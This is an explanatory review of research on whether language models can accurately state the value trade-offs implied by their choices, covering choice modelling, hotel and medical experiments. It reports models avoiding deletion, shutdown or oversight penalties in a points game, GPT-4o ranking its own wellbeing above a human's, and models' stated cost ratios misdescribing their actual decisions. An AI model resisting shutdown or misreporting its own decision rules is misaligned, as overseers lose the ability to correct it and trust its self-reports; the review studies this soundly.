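# Whether language models can accurately report the value trade-offs their own choices imply

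## What does it mean for a model to report its trade-offs accurately?

People use large language models to book travel, assess medical cases and carry out tasks on a computer, and much of this work involves giving up some of one good to get more of another. A model that picks hotel rooms weighs comfort against price, and one that reads patient records weighs the harm of a missed illness against the harm of a false alarm. A researcher can work out from many such decisions how much of one good the model gives up for the other.

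An easier way to learn a model's trade-offs is to ask it. The model will readily give a figure, but the figure is useful only if it matches what the model does when it has to choose. The question here is whether the two match. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet, so developers may want to rely on the model's own account for the rest.

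### From forced choices to an exchange rate

An exchange rate here is how much of one good a chooser would give up for one unit of another and be indifferent to the swap. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution or, when one of the goods is money, willingness to pay. They often infer it from choices instead of asking people directly. For example, *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?* derives what people would pay per life saved from their choices between programmes.

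The usual tool is the forced choice, a question that the model must answer with one of the listed options. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in price, floor, view and a few other features, and told them to answer only A or B. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a looser design that lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to a moral dilemma, but leaves those answers out when it ranks their values.

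Suppose a model works as an assistant at a company that has leaked its customers' data. It can spend money to warn some of the people affected, or spend nothing and warn nobody. An experimenter presents this choice several hundred times, varying the number of people and the cost. If the model pays $900 to warn three people but refuses at $1,500, its break-even point for three people lies between those amounts. *Preferences for health insurance in Germany and the Netherlands* describes the same logic for human respondents, where a refused offer lies below the line of indifference, an accepted offer lies above it, and repeated choices trace the line.

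Real answers are messier than that. A model may pay at $1,300 and refuse at $1,100. So researchers fit a discrete-choice model, which gives each option a probability:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w_1 d_1+w_2 d_2))}$$

Here $d_1$ is how many more people option A warns than option B, and $d_2$ is how many more dollars A costs. The attribute weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how strongly each difference affects the choice. The fitted weights are the pair that makes the observed answers most probable.

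Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 per person and −0.002 per dollar. Each additional person then multiplies the odds of paying by about 2.2, and each additional $100 multiplies them by about 0.8. The model is indifferent when the weighted sum is zero, since P(A) is then one half. One person adds 0.8 to the sum, and it takes 0.8 / 0.002 = $400 to cancel that. The choice-implied rate, which is the exchange rate estimated from the choices, is therefore the ratio of the two weights' sizes, or $400 per person.

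Now the experimenter asks the model how much the company should spend to warn one person, and the model answers $1,000. At this stated rate, the company should pay up to $3,000 to warn three people, but the model's choices imply a break-even cost of $1,200. If the warning costs $1,500, the company should pay according to the stated rate, but the weights give 0.8 × 3 − 0.002 × 1,500 = −0.6, which corresponds to a 35% chance that the model chooses to pay.

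| Cost of warning three people | Decision that follows from the stated rate | Chance of paying, from the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | pay | 65% |
| $1,500 | pay | 35% |
| $2,500 | pay | 7% |
| $3,500 | do not pay | 1% |

Each weight means little without the other. Doubling both leaves the rate at $400 and only makes the choices more decisive, so the chance of paying $1,500 drops from 35% to 23%. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fits such a model to medical decisions and gives all its results as ratios because the choices cannot determine the absolute scale of the weights.

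Language models are easier to measure than human subjects in one respect, because a model scores every candidate word before it writes one. The gap between its scores for "A" and "B" is the quantity in the inner brackets of the formula. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses these gaps directly. It also cautions that these one-word answers reflect quick association rather than step-by-step reasoning, so a rate that holds for them may not hold when a model reasons first.

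A fitted rate can also be meaningless. Reusens and colleagues dropped several small models because some always chose the first option, the fitted weights explained little of the behaviour, and price sometimes had a positive weight, which implies that raising an option's price made the model more likely to choose it. Even a sensible fit can produce an unreliable ratio. If the true weight on dollars in the leak example were −0.0002, the rate would be $4,000 instead of $400. Carson (2019) shows that the standard error of a willingness to pay computed this way is strictly undefined, because the estimate always leaves some chance that the weight on cost is arbitrarily close to zero.

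The $400 figure also depends on assumptions about the model's beliefs. If the model treats half the warnings as lost to a spam folder, the same choices imply $800 per person who actually learns of the leak. Yamin and colleagues address this by separately asking their models how probable the illness is before fitting the costs. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, go further and estimate short-sighted planning and random lapses alongside the preferences, so that mistakes aren't counted as values. The rate may also differ between settings. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) tests for this by refitting the weights at each level of stakes.

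Much of the literature calls the choice-implied rate a "revealed" preference, which causes some confusion because papers use the word differently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses it for the choices a model makes in concrete scenarios, as opposed to the principles it states in the abstract. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that a choice in a made-up scenario is just another statement, because nothing follows from it. In its own experiments, models have to carry out the tasks they pick. By that standard, the data-leak experiment compares two kinds of statement. The comparison is still informative, because the two ought to agree, but agreement would not prove that the model spends real money at the same rate.

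### What a report can look like

The $1,000 answer is the simplest kind of self-report, a single stated rate. Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a similar rate when they have it state how bad a missed illness is relative to a false alarm. They ask once about the medical field in general and again with a particular patient's details, in case the model describes its own policy better when given a specific case.

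When a choice involves more than two goods, researchers usually ask the model for a list of weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) have a model choose on behalf of invented characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and then ask how heavily it weighs ceiling height, floor area and the other attributes. These weights depend on the units used. Suppose the leak questions run from 0 to 10 people and from $0 to $5,000, and a model trades at $400 per person. Over these ranges, people have a weight of 8 and money a weight of 10. If the model reports "people 8, money 10", it is accurate, even though it seems to put money first. Anyone comparing reported weights with fitted ones has to make sure that both use the same unit.

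A third option is to ask the model to predict its own choices instead of stating weights. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) asks the model, before it reasons about an ethical dilemma, to forecast the probabilities it will assign to two actions after reasoning at length. Blandfort and Pawar ask for rates of behaviour, such as how often the model would abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. In the leak example, the question would be how often the model would pay $1,500 to warn three people, and the right answer is 35%. These forms of report can disagree. A model could predict most of its choices well without knowing the rate they imply, and so state a wrong one, such as $1,000.

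Whatever form the report takes, it and the choices have to come from separate conversations. A model bases its answers on the text in its context window. If that text already contains twenty of its own decisions about the leak, the model can work out the $400 from them, as any outside reader could. If the report comes first, a model that has just written "$1,000" may make choices that fit the figure. Plunkett and colleagues therefore never let a model choose and report in the same window. To get the weights, they present a new pair of options and ask only for the weights, so the model has no earlier decisions to infer them from. This separation is hard to achieve with people. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had participants choose among hypothetical schools and then report their weights in the same sitting, presumably with the choices still fresh in memory.

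### How to measure the match

A report is faithful if it matches the model's measured choices, regardless of why it matches. Studies differ in important ways on what they count as a match.

Most studies of weight lists use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the attributes with high fitted weights also get high reported ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) defines faithfulness as this correlation. Correlation ignores the scale of the weights, which the choices can't determine anyway, but it also ignores any constant added to every weight. If the fitted weights for three attributes are 10, 20 and 30 and the model reports 50, 60 and 70, the correlation is 1. Yet the top attribute counts three times as much as the bottom one according to the choices, and only 1.4 times as much according to the report. Someone who used the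 report to predict trade-offs between those two attributes would be off by a factor of more than two.

Getting the signs right can also raise the correlation, even if the sizes are missing. Plunkett and colleagues draw the weights they train into their models evenly from −100 to 100. A report that gave only the correct sign of each weight ("plus, minus, plus") would still correlate with those weights at about 0.87. Correlation is useless for checking a single exchange rate, because with only two weights it is always 1 or −1 unless the two actual weights or the two reported weights are equal.

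Even a respondent with perfect self-knowledge would not get a correlation of 1 between stated and fitted weights, because fitted weights are estimated from a limited number of choices. It is therefore a mistake to read a moderate correlation as ignorance. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated respondents who chose exactly according to the weights they stated, then fitted weights to those choices in the usual way. The average correlation was 0.79. Their first group of human participants reached 0.52, which is clearly lower, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 1 would suggest. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found higher figures for people, with averages from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because Morris and colleagues correlate the weights within each person,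 while Cash and Oppenheimer take one attribute at a time and correlate across people.

For an exchange rate, the natural measure is the ratio error, which is the stated rate divided by the choice-implied rate. In the leak example it is 1,000 / 400, or 2.5. Researchers often take its logarithm, so that stating $160 counts as the same size of error as stating $1,000. Unlike correlation, the ratio error shows whether the stated rate is too high or too low. It also has the weakness that Carson describes, because a poorly estimated weight on cost can make the choice-implied rate far too large. For predicted choices, the equivalent measure is the difference between the predicted and measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar report the average size of this difference and, separately, its average with the sign kept, which shows whether models systematically understate a behaviour.

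The measure closest to practical use is the share of choices that the stated rate predicts. Yamin and colleagues compute the decision that would follow from a model's stated costs in each case and count how often the model made it. They then do the same with the fitted costs, because the first figure is hard to interpret without the second. In the four rows of the table above, the stated rate would predict about 51% of the model's choices. The fitted weights would predict only about 80%, because choices near the break-even point are close to random. The stated rate would therefore predict about 29 percentage points fewer of the choices than the fitted weights, and no report could have predicted the remaining 20.

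This share depends heavily on which questions the experimenter picks. The two rates imply different choices for three people only when the cost is between $1,200 and $3,000. A test with no costs in that range would show no disagreement, even with a stated rate two and a half times too high. Cash and Oppenheimer found that people's stated weights predicted a different choice from their fitted weights in only 16 to 21% of decisions, in the same studies where the correlations were 0.34 to 0.54. Both measures describe the same errors, but the percentages make them seem much smaller.

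### Faithful reports and introspection

None of these measures shows where a correct report comes from. A model might answer "$400" because something in the process that drives its choices also shaped the answer, or because a sensible assistant would say $400 and the model happens to choose as a sensible assistant would. The report is faithful either way. Atkinson and colleagues call only the first case "introspection", where the report is accurate and also arises from the process it describes. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, likewise require accuracy and a causal link. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, find that too weak, since a model that reads its own transcripts would pass, and so would any other model that read them. They also require privileged access, meaning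 that the model must describe itself better than another model with the same information can, which experimenters can test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers "self-modeling" for a model's forecasts of its own answers and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states. Plunkett and colleagues tell the model to introspect in their prompts but take no position on whether it does.

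## Do a model's choices imply a stable exchange rate at all?

A model's report of its exchange rate can be right or wrong only if its choices imply a fixed rate. The data-leak example assumed a fixed rate of $400 per person, so the model's answer of $1,000 was clearly too high. But if the same model would pay up to $900 per person when it reasoned before choosing, its answer would be nearly right for those choices and still far too high for the rest. The mismatch would then reveal little about the model's ability to report its own trade-offs.

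### Exchange rates from pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure language models' trade-offs. They assembled 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between two at a time, answering only A or B. They showed each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order.

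The discrete-choice model described earlier puts weights on the features of an option. Mazeika and colleagues ignore features and give every outcome its own utility $\mu$, along with a variance $\sigma^2$ for how much that utility fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

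where $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the denominator gives 84%.

To get exchange rates, they applied this procedure to outcomes that contain a quantity, such as a number of lives saved in some country. They then fitted a curve to the utilities of each good $X$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

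On such a curve, every doubling adds the same amount of utility, so going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The model is indifferent between $N_i$ units of one good and $N_j$ units of another when both have the same utility. If the two curves share a slope $a$, this happens at

$$\frac{N_i}{N_j}=\exp\left(\frac{b_j-b_i}{a}\right)$$

which is the same exchange rate at every quantity. If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity. Suppose a model trades 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and the slopes are 1.25 for American lives and 1 for Japanese ones. It would then trade only about 400 American lives for 100 Japanese ones. The rate has dropped from 10 to 4, even though the choices are perfectly consistent.

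Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, chose as if one Japanese life were worth roughly 10 American lives, and one atheist's life roughly 10 Christian lives. Its choices also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people over another's if asked outright, but they report no measurement of this.

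There is good evidence that such choices aren't random. A model's preferences are incoherent if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of utilities can reproduce that cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* repeats the paired-choice procedure on more recent models and again finds coherent preferences. GPT-4o's utilities also changed little when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions.

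But these robustness checks correlate whole lists of utilities, and an exchange rate is more sensitive to small changes in utility than those correlations are. The utilities range from about −3 to 3. If the slope is 1, raising the curve for one country by 0.7 doubles the value of its lives relative to lives in every other country, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. A shift of that size in a few outcomes would hardly lower the correlation across a long list.

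The 10-to-1 figures also come from immediate one-letter answers. Mazeika later remarked that the rates move much closer to 1 when models can reason first, and he compared this to the difference between quick and deliberate judgement in people. He thinks the utilities are still meaningful, but that the value a model places on an outcome depends on how much computation it can spend. If he is right, GPT-4o has at least two exchange rates between American and Japanese lives, depending on whether it reasons before answering.

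It is also debatable what the quick rates measure. The model has to say which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, so each option works like a piece of news. A critic of the paper pointed out that news can carry information beyond the lives it mentions. If doctors save a Nigerian from malaria, that is simply good news, but if they save an American from it, there may be an outbreak in the United States. A model could therefore prefer the Nigerian option while valuing both lives equally. Mazeika replied that adding "who would otherwise die" to the descriptions had little effect on the size of the utilities. That wording removes some of the ambiguity, but it is still surprising for an American to have malaria, so a fitted rate can mix the model's values with its beliefs, as with the spam folder in the leak example.

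### What happens when one option improves

Random triples are an easy test of coherence, because most of them contain outcomes of very different value. A model is unlikely to rank a kayak, an asteroid impact and a fall in global poverty inconsistently. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports a harder test. It takes 100 outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and adds three worse and three better versions of each, making 100 seven-step ladders. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before.

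When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They also chose between each step and a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. As a person's happiness becomes more intense, a coherent model should not become less likely to choose it over the alligator. GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose it at two points on the happiness ladder, first when "mild, low-key happiness" changed to ordinary happiness and again at the very top.

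Across 16 model configurations, the probability rose without a dip in only 59.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5, before its developers trained it as an assistant, to 80.1% for a version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Incoherent Values?* also finds that letting models reason generally raises the rate, while size alone doesn't determine it. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and 58.6% in its two configurations, and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1% and 74.3%.

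The paper treats every dip as incoherence, which is probably too strict. The alligator example uses only 20 trials per step. If a model's true probability rises from 50% to 60% between two steps, the results will still show a dip by chance about one time in five, and every ladder has six intervals where a dip can appear. A dip from 90% to 80% also isn't a preference cycle, since the model still prefers the happiness at both steps. The broader trend is much more orderly than you would expect from the 59.5% figure. On average, a curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in the choice probabilities.

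Dips do pose a problem for an exchange rate when they occur near the break-even point. If a language model reliably pays $900 to warn three people, refuses at $1,200 and pays again at $1,500, it has three break-even points. A discrete-choice model fitted to those answers will still return a single rate, and a researcher has to look at the choice probabilities at each cost to notice that the language model's choices contradict it.

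### Break-even points in a game and a hotel

Some models may not trade off certain goods at all. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested this with penalties to the model itself. In its game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but picking 3 also brings a penalty with an intensity from 0 to 10. Depending on the version, the penalty is deletion, shutdown, human oversight, restricted capabilities or reduced computing power. A sixth version has no penalty, but picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers ran each version 50 times at every intensity on eight models and calculated the intensity at which a model becomes as likely to pass up the third point as to take it.

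Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, and only about a third had a break-even point within the scale. Mikaelson and colleagues classify 5 combinations as showing coherent trade-offs and 26 as showing none. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise points, so a model that always picks 3 is following instructions, and its break-even point may lie beyond the scale. Small irregularities can also weaken a model's classification. GPT-4o went from always picking 3 to never picking it as the threat of deletion grew, which is about as strong a response as possible, but the researchers class this as a weak trade-off because the decline wasn't steady.

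The game does show that a rate isn't always the right description. Claude Opus 4.1 took the third point when the deletion intensity was 0 and never took it at any higher intensity. In most other scenarios, it took the point regardless of the consequences. If someone asked this model how many points would make up for a small risk of deletion, a number would be a less faithful answer than "I don't accept that risk for a point." The experiment never varied the number of points, so a larger reward might change the choice.

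The hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues expressed exchange rates in money, which makes it easier to see how much they vary. The table below shows estimated willingness to pay for access to the hotel club, in Hong Kong dollars per night. An earlier study of human guests estimated it at HK$437.

| What the prompt contains about the guest | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
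| Nothing | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| A student on a tight budget | −190 | 160 | no estimate (always chose the cheapest room) |
| A business traveller whose company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |

Most of this movement is a coherent response to the prompt, which makes the model an assistant that decides on the guest's behalf. An assistant should spend less of a student's money than of a company's. Examples of the guest's past choices also give the model a reason to adjust. After three examples in which the guest took the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and about 10 for Gemini.

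The largest figures shouldn't be taken literally, though. Room prices in the experiment ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so no choice involved a price difference above HK$1,600. Gemini's choices therefore can't show that it would pay HK$92,562 for breakfast and cocktails. When the company pays, price hardly affects the choice, so the estimate has the problem that Carson describes. Even Llama's HK$1,874 is slightly above the largest price difference tested.

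Shifts in value caused by wording are harder to justify. The original prompt says the club includes extra services "such as breakfast and evening cocktails served in the panoramic restaurant." When the researchers removed this description, Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Part of the drop is reasonable, because a club with free breakfast is worth more than one the guest knows nothing about. But Reusens and colleagues suspect that the description's length also contributed. If so, a hotel could sway a travel assistant just by writing more about a feature.

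The order of the options also affected the models' choices. According to the fitted weights, being listed first was worth about HK$960 to Llama, nearly twice as much as a harbour view, and about HK$100 to Gemini. The choice model has a separate term for position, so this bias doesn't directly affect the other rates. But it means Llama would often choose a different room if someone swapped the two descriptions.

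### Evidence for stable preferences

If models had no lasting preferences, their past choices would not help predict new ones. Tim Hua and colleagues (2026) tested this with 43,960 chat questions that Zhang and colleagues had written to bring pairs of values into conflict. The questions cover 3,302 values, such as "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". An automatic grader scored how strongly each answer expressed the two values at stake. Hua and colleagues then used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value a single strength and predicts which of two values will win from the difference in their strengths. They fitted it on 90% of the questions and predicted the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits.

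The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each value appears in fewer than 30 questions on average, so some of the errors must come from having too little data. The shortage of data can't explain the differences between models, since they all answered the same questions. Grok-4 seems to have much more consistent priorities than o4-mini, at least among the values in this dataset.

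The rankings also carried over to longer conversations to some extent. An automated auditor talked to four of the models over several turns about 20 pairs of values, and the results matched the rankings more often than chance. They matched more often when the two values were far apart in the ranking. But the rankings didn't predict refusals. When Hua and colleagues rewrote borderline requests to appeal to the values a model ranked highest, the model generally refused just as often.

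In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models had to start on the tasks they picked, so their choices had consequences. The models largely agreed about which questions they would rather answer. For instance, they preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. The median correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.79 for question types and between 0.5 and 0.6 for tasks from different industries. Unreliable choices would tend to pull these correlations towards zero, so the agreement suggests that the preferences are real. More capable models also had fewer cycles in their preferences between questions. The evidence is weaker for the industry tasks, where the link between capability and coherence mostly disappeared once the researchers excluded models with a strong bias towards options in one position.

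The same study estimates how much certain features of a question affect models' choices, which comes closer to an exchange rate. A question's rating, which reflects how likely models are to choose it, rises by 204 points if they could be very helpful by answering it and falls by 310 if the asker wouldn't welcome an honest answer. The first effect therefore offsets about two thirds of the second. This ratio comes from pooling 20 models that often disagreed about which questions had these features, so it may not describe any one of them well.

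These findings are consistent with the evidence of instability, because a ranking can be stable while the exchange rates aren't. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, for example, twelve models chose between portfolios with different average returns and risks. They ranked the portfolios consistently and almost never produced cycles. But the strength of a preference changed when an option moved to a different position, or when the researchers added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

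The choices that determine an exchange rate are those where the model is nearly indifferent, and these are the easiest to flip by changing the wording or order. Stable choices, such as preferring a rescued child to a kayak, contribute little to the estimate. Mazeika and colleagues found that in close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome was in that position. They interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference, and treating such pairs as 50-50 improved their predictions. Yamin and colleagues found that the cost ratios behind medical decisions were fairly coherent, but not perfectly consistent.

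### What a shifting rate means for self-reports

If the rate depends on the context, a single stated number can't match all of a model's choices. Llama's rate for club access was HK$1,874 with the long description and HK$864 with the short one. The single figure that keeps the larger error smallest is HK$1,272, which is still off by a factor of 1.47 in both cases. If the choices also include the business traveller, the smallest possible error rises to a factor of about 3.4. A model with perfect knowledge of its own choices would do no better, because the error comes from asking for one number.

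Reasoning creates a similar problem, which may affect many comparisons of reports and choices. Researchers often collect choices as single letters, while a model describing its values in words has room to reason. Suppose GPT-4o says that an American life and a Japanese life are worth the same. This is wrong by a factor of 10 for its immediate choices, but it may be close to correct for the choices it makes after reasoning. To test whether the model can describe its trade-offs, an experimenter would have to allow the same amount of reasoning for the report and the choices.

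The wording should match as well. Shen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of measuring a model's values and found that the results vary with changes to the prompt and answer format that don't affect the meaning. An experimenter can estimate how much of a mismatch between the stated and choice-implied rates is due to wording by measuring the choice-implied rate under several equivalent wordings. If those rates range from $300 to $600 per person, a stated rate of $500 is as accurate as can be expected, but a stated rate of $1,000 is too high under every wording.

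But instability doesn't excuse every wrong report, because some of the shifts are regular enough for a model to describe. A model could report that it would pay much more for the club on behalf of a business traveller than on behalf of a student, or whether the order of two rooms affects its choice. If Llama answered that order makes no difference, it would be wrong about its own behaviour despite its unstable exchange rates.

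## When asked outright, do models state the trade-offs they act on?

The most direct test comes from medicine, where diagnosing illness more readily means missing fewer cases but alarming more healthy people. Yamin and colleagues used language models' diagnoses to estimate how heavily the models weigh each kind of error, then asked the same models to state those weights.

They tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at its Minimal and High reasoning settings). The models had to recognise structural heart disease in hospital patients, diabetes or prediabetes in respondents to a US health survey, and fever and colic in children.

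### From diagnoses to costs

The researchers describe each patient's case in a sentence or two and ask the model how likely the illness is. In a separate query, they ask for a decision. The model can call the patient ill or not ill, or defer by answering that it can't decide. The researchers don't mention how bad a mistake would be in either query.

The analysis assumes that the model roughly tries to keep its expected cost low. If the patient is ill with probability $p$, the three options cost

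$$\text{ill: }(1-p)\,c_{FP}\qquad\text{not ill: }p\,c_{FN}\qquad\text{defer: }c_{D}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative (a missed illness) and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. A discrete-choice model then recovers the ratios between these costs from the observed decisions.

Leaving deferral aside, calling the patient ill is the cheaper option when

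$$p>\frac{1}{1+c_{FN}/c_{FP}}$$

If a false negative is 10 times as bad as a false positive, the model should diagnose any patient whose probability of illness is above 9%. If it is only 3 times as bad, the threshold is 25%. A model that states a ratio of 10 but acts on a ratio of 3 will therefore fail to diagnose patients between 9% and 25%, even though its stated ratio implies that it should.

Deferral splits that threshold into two. Suppose a false negative is 3 times as bad as a false positive, and deferring is 0.3 times as bad as a false positive. The model should answer "not ill" below 10% and "ill" above 70%, and defer in between. A researcher can calculate both ratios from those two cut-offs. If deferring does almost no harm, the model should defer for nearly every patient. If deferring is as bad as a false positive, the model should never defer, because calling the patient ill can't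 have a higher expected loss than that.

Finally, the researchers ask the model to put numbers on the three costs, first as if it were helping to design a diagnostic system and then for a particular patient.

### How well the stated costs matched

All the models stated a higher penalty for false negatives, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied. GPT-5 also overstated the relative penalty for deferring at both reasoning settings. The table shows how often each set of penalties, combined with the model's own probabilities, led to the decision the model made.

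| Model | Stated costs, general question | Stated costs, given the patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

Picking one of the three options at random would match a third of the decisions on average, whatever the model chooses. GPT-5 Minimal's stated costs matched fewer than that, so they must be systematically wrong. Llama's stated costs describe its decisions almost as well as its fitted costs do, but mainly because the fitted costs also describe them poorly.

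Seeing the patient improved the match for Llama and GPT-5 Minimal but worsened it for DeepSeek-R1, so the average stayed at about 45%.

The averages combine very different results for different illnesses. GPT-5 High's general answer matched 81.5% of its heart disease decisions, close to the 84.3% matched by the fitted costs. GPT-5 Minimal's answer matched none of its diabetes decisions, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%. Yamin and colleagues note that some models almost always defer, which probably explains why none matched. If GPT-5 Minimal deferred for nearly every respondent, but its stated cost of deferral was high enough to rule out deferring, nearly every prediction based on its answer would be wrong. That mismatch would be real, but it would have little to do with how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

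Diabetes accounts for much of the overall gap. Across all four illnesses, the fitted costs matched 73% of decisions and the general stated costs matched 45%. Without diabetes, they matched 68% and 50%.

### Is the comparison fair?

The fitted costs have an advantage because they are tested on the same decisions they were fitted to. But only three numbers were fitted to a long list of decisions, so this probably inflates the match rate only slightly. Fitting also doesn't guarantee a higher match rate, because it maximises the probability of the whole set of decisions, while the match rate counts only how often the model took the lowest-cost option. In three of the 16 combinations of model and illness, the general stated costs matched more decisions than the fitted ones did. These were Llama for colic and fever, and GPT-5 High for colic.

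A bigger advantage is that fitted costs can compensate for wrong probabilities. Suppose a model treats a false negative as 10 times worse than a false positive, but acts on probabilities half as large as the ones it reports. It then diagnoses patients only when their reported probability is above 18%, so the analysis returns a ratio of 4.5. If the model states a ratio of 10, it appears to exaggerate, even though its answer is correct and the error is in the reported probabilities.

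Yamin and colleagues ran several checks on the probabilities. Adding random noise that shifted them by about 10% on average changed the typical fitted ratio by at most 2.5%. Repeated answers from the same model varied more than that, by roughly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but using the average of five answers instead of a single one moved the ratios by less than 2%. The researchers also asked for the probabilities with a set of costs already in the prompt, in case including them changed the estimates. This made little difference to the fitted ratios, except for Llama's.

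These checks work well for noisy probabilities. They are less informative about a consistent difference between the probabilities a model reports and the ones it acts on, as in the halving example, because averaging five answers with the same bias does not remove the bias.

Another version of the experiment gives some evidence of such a difference. Its decision query included the probability that the model had given in a separate conversation. If the model had already been acting on that number, repeating it should have changed little. But the models became more decisive, and the fitted cost of deferral rose. Costs fitted to the new decisions matched 85% of Llama's and 100% of GPT-5 High's. The prompt didn't say where the estimate came from, so the models may have taken it as new evidence from an outside source. Either way, their original decisions don't seem to have come from weighing the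 reported probability against a fixed set of costs.

This version would also be a fairer test of the stated costs, because a model asked to put numbers on costs may well give figures suited to a decision-maker who works with explicit probabilities. GPT-5 stated a higher relative cost of deferral than its original decisions implied, so its answers may describe its decisions better when it is given a probability.

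Another problem is that the two queries describe deferral differently. In the decision query, a model defers by answering "No" when asked whether it can make a decision, which sounds like a question about confidence. The query about costs calls it "deferring to further testing", which sounds like a medical procedure with a price. A model could therefore treat further tests as expensive and still answer "No" because it can't diagnose diabetes from a few survey answers.

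*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the qualities they rewarded when rating AI responses. The two had almost no relationship when the researchers measured each quality with a textual stand-in, but the relationship was positive when they used other participants' impressions of the responses. The raters' self-knowledge was the same in both analyses, so the low figure partly reflected a poor measure of what they meant.

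The most serious problem is that Yamin and colleagues never asked the models about their own decisions. They say they asked which cost ratios the models are using, but their prompts asked what the relative costs "should be". A doctor could truthfully say both that missing heart disease should count as 10 times worse than a false alarm and that they act as if it were only 3 times worse. *Me, Myself, and π* comes closer to asking about the model itself when it asks for a forecast and tells the model to focus on its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model".

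The study therefore gives good evidence that a model's opinion about how errors should be weighed is a poor guide to its diagnoses. This matters because a hospital that asks a model how it weighs errors may instead get its opinion about how they should be weighed. The study is weaker evidence that models can't describe their own trade-offs. To test that, the researchers would need to ask a question such as "Judging by the decisions you would make, how many false alarms do you accept to avoid one missed illness?"

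### Setting the rate in the prompt

If a model's own account of its costs is unreliable, a user could specify the costs instead. Yamin and colleagues tried this by adding a set of costs to the decision prompt and fitting the ratios again. They measured progress toward the specified ratio on a logarithmic scale, so a model that starts at 2 and moves to 4 when the prompt specifies 8 has gone halfway.

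The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 High was the most likely to land near the target, which the researchers define as covering 80% to 120% of the distance. GPT-5 Minimal was the most likely to stop short, Llama to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 to move the wrong way. The false-negative ratio moved the wrong way more often than the deferral ratio did.

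This result makes it harder to attribute the whole mismatch to the "should be" wording. When the prompt gives the costs, a model could easily repeat the correct ratio, yet its decisions often imply a different one. At least part of the problem seems to be that models don't reliably make decisions that match a number they've been given.

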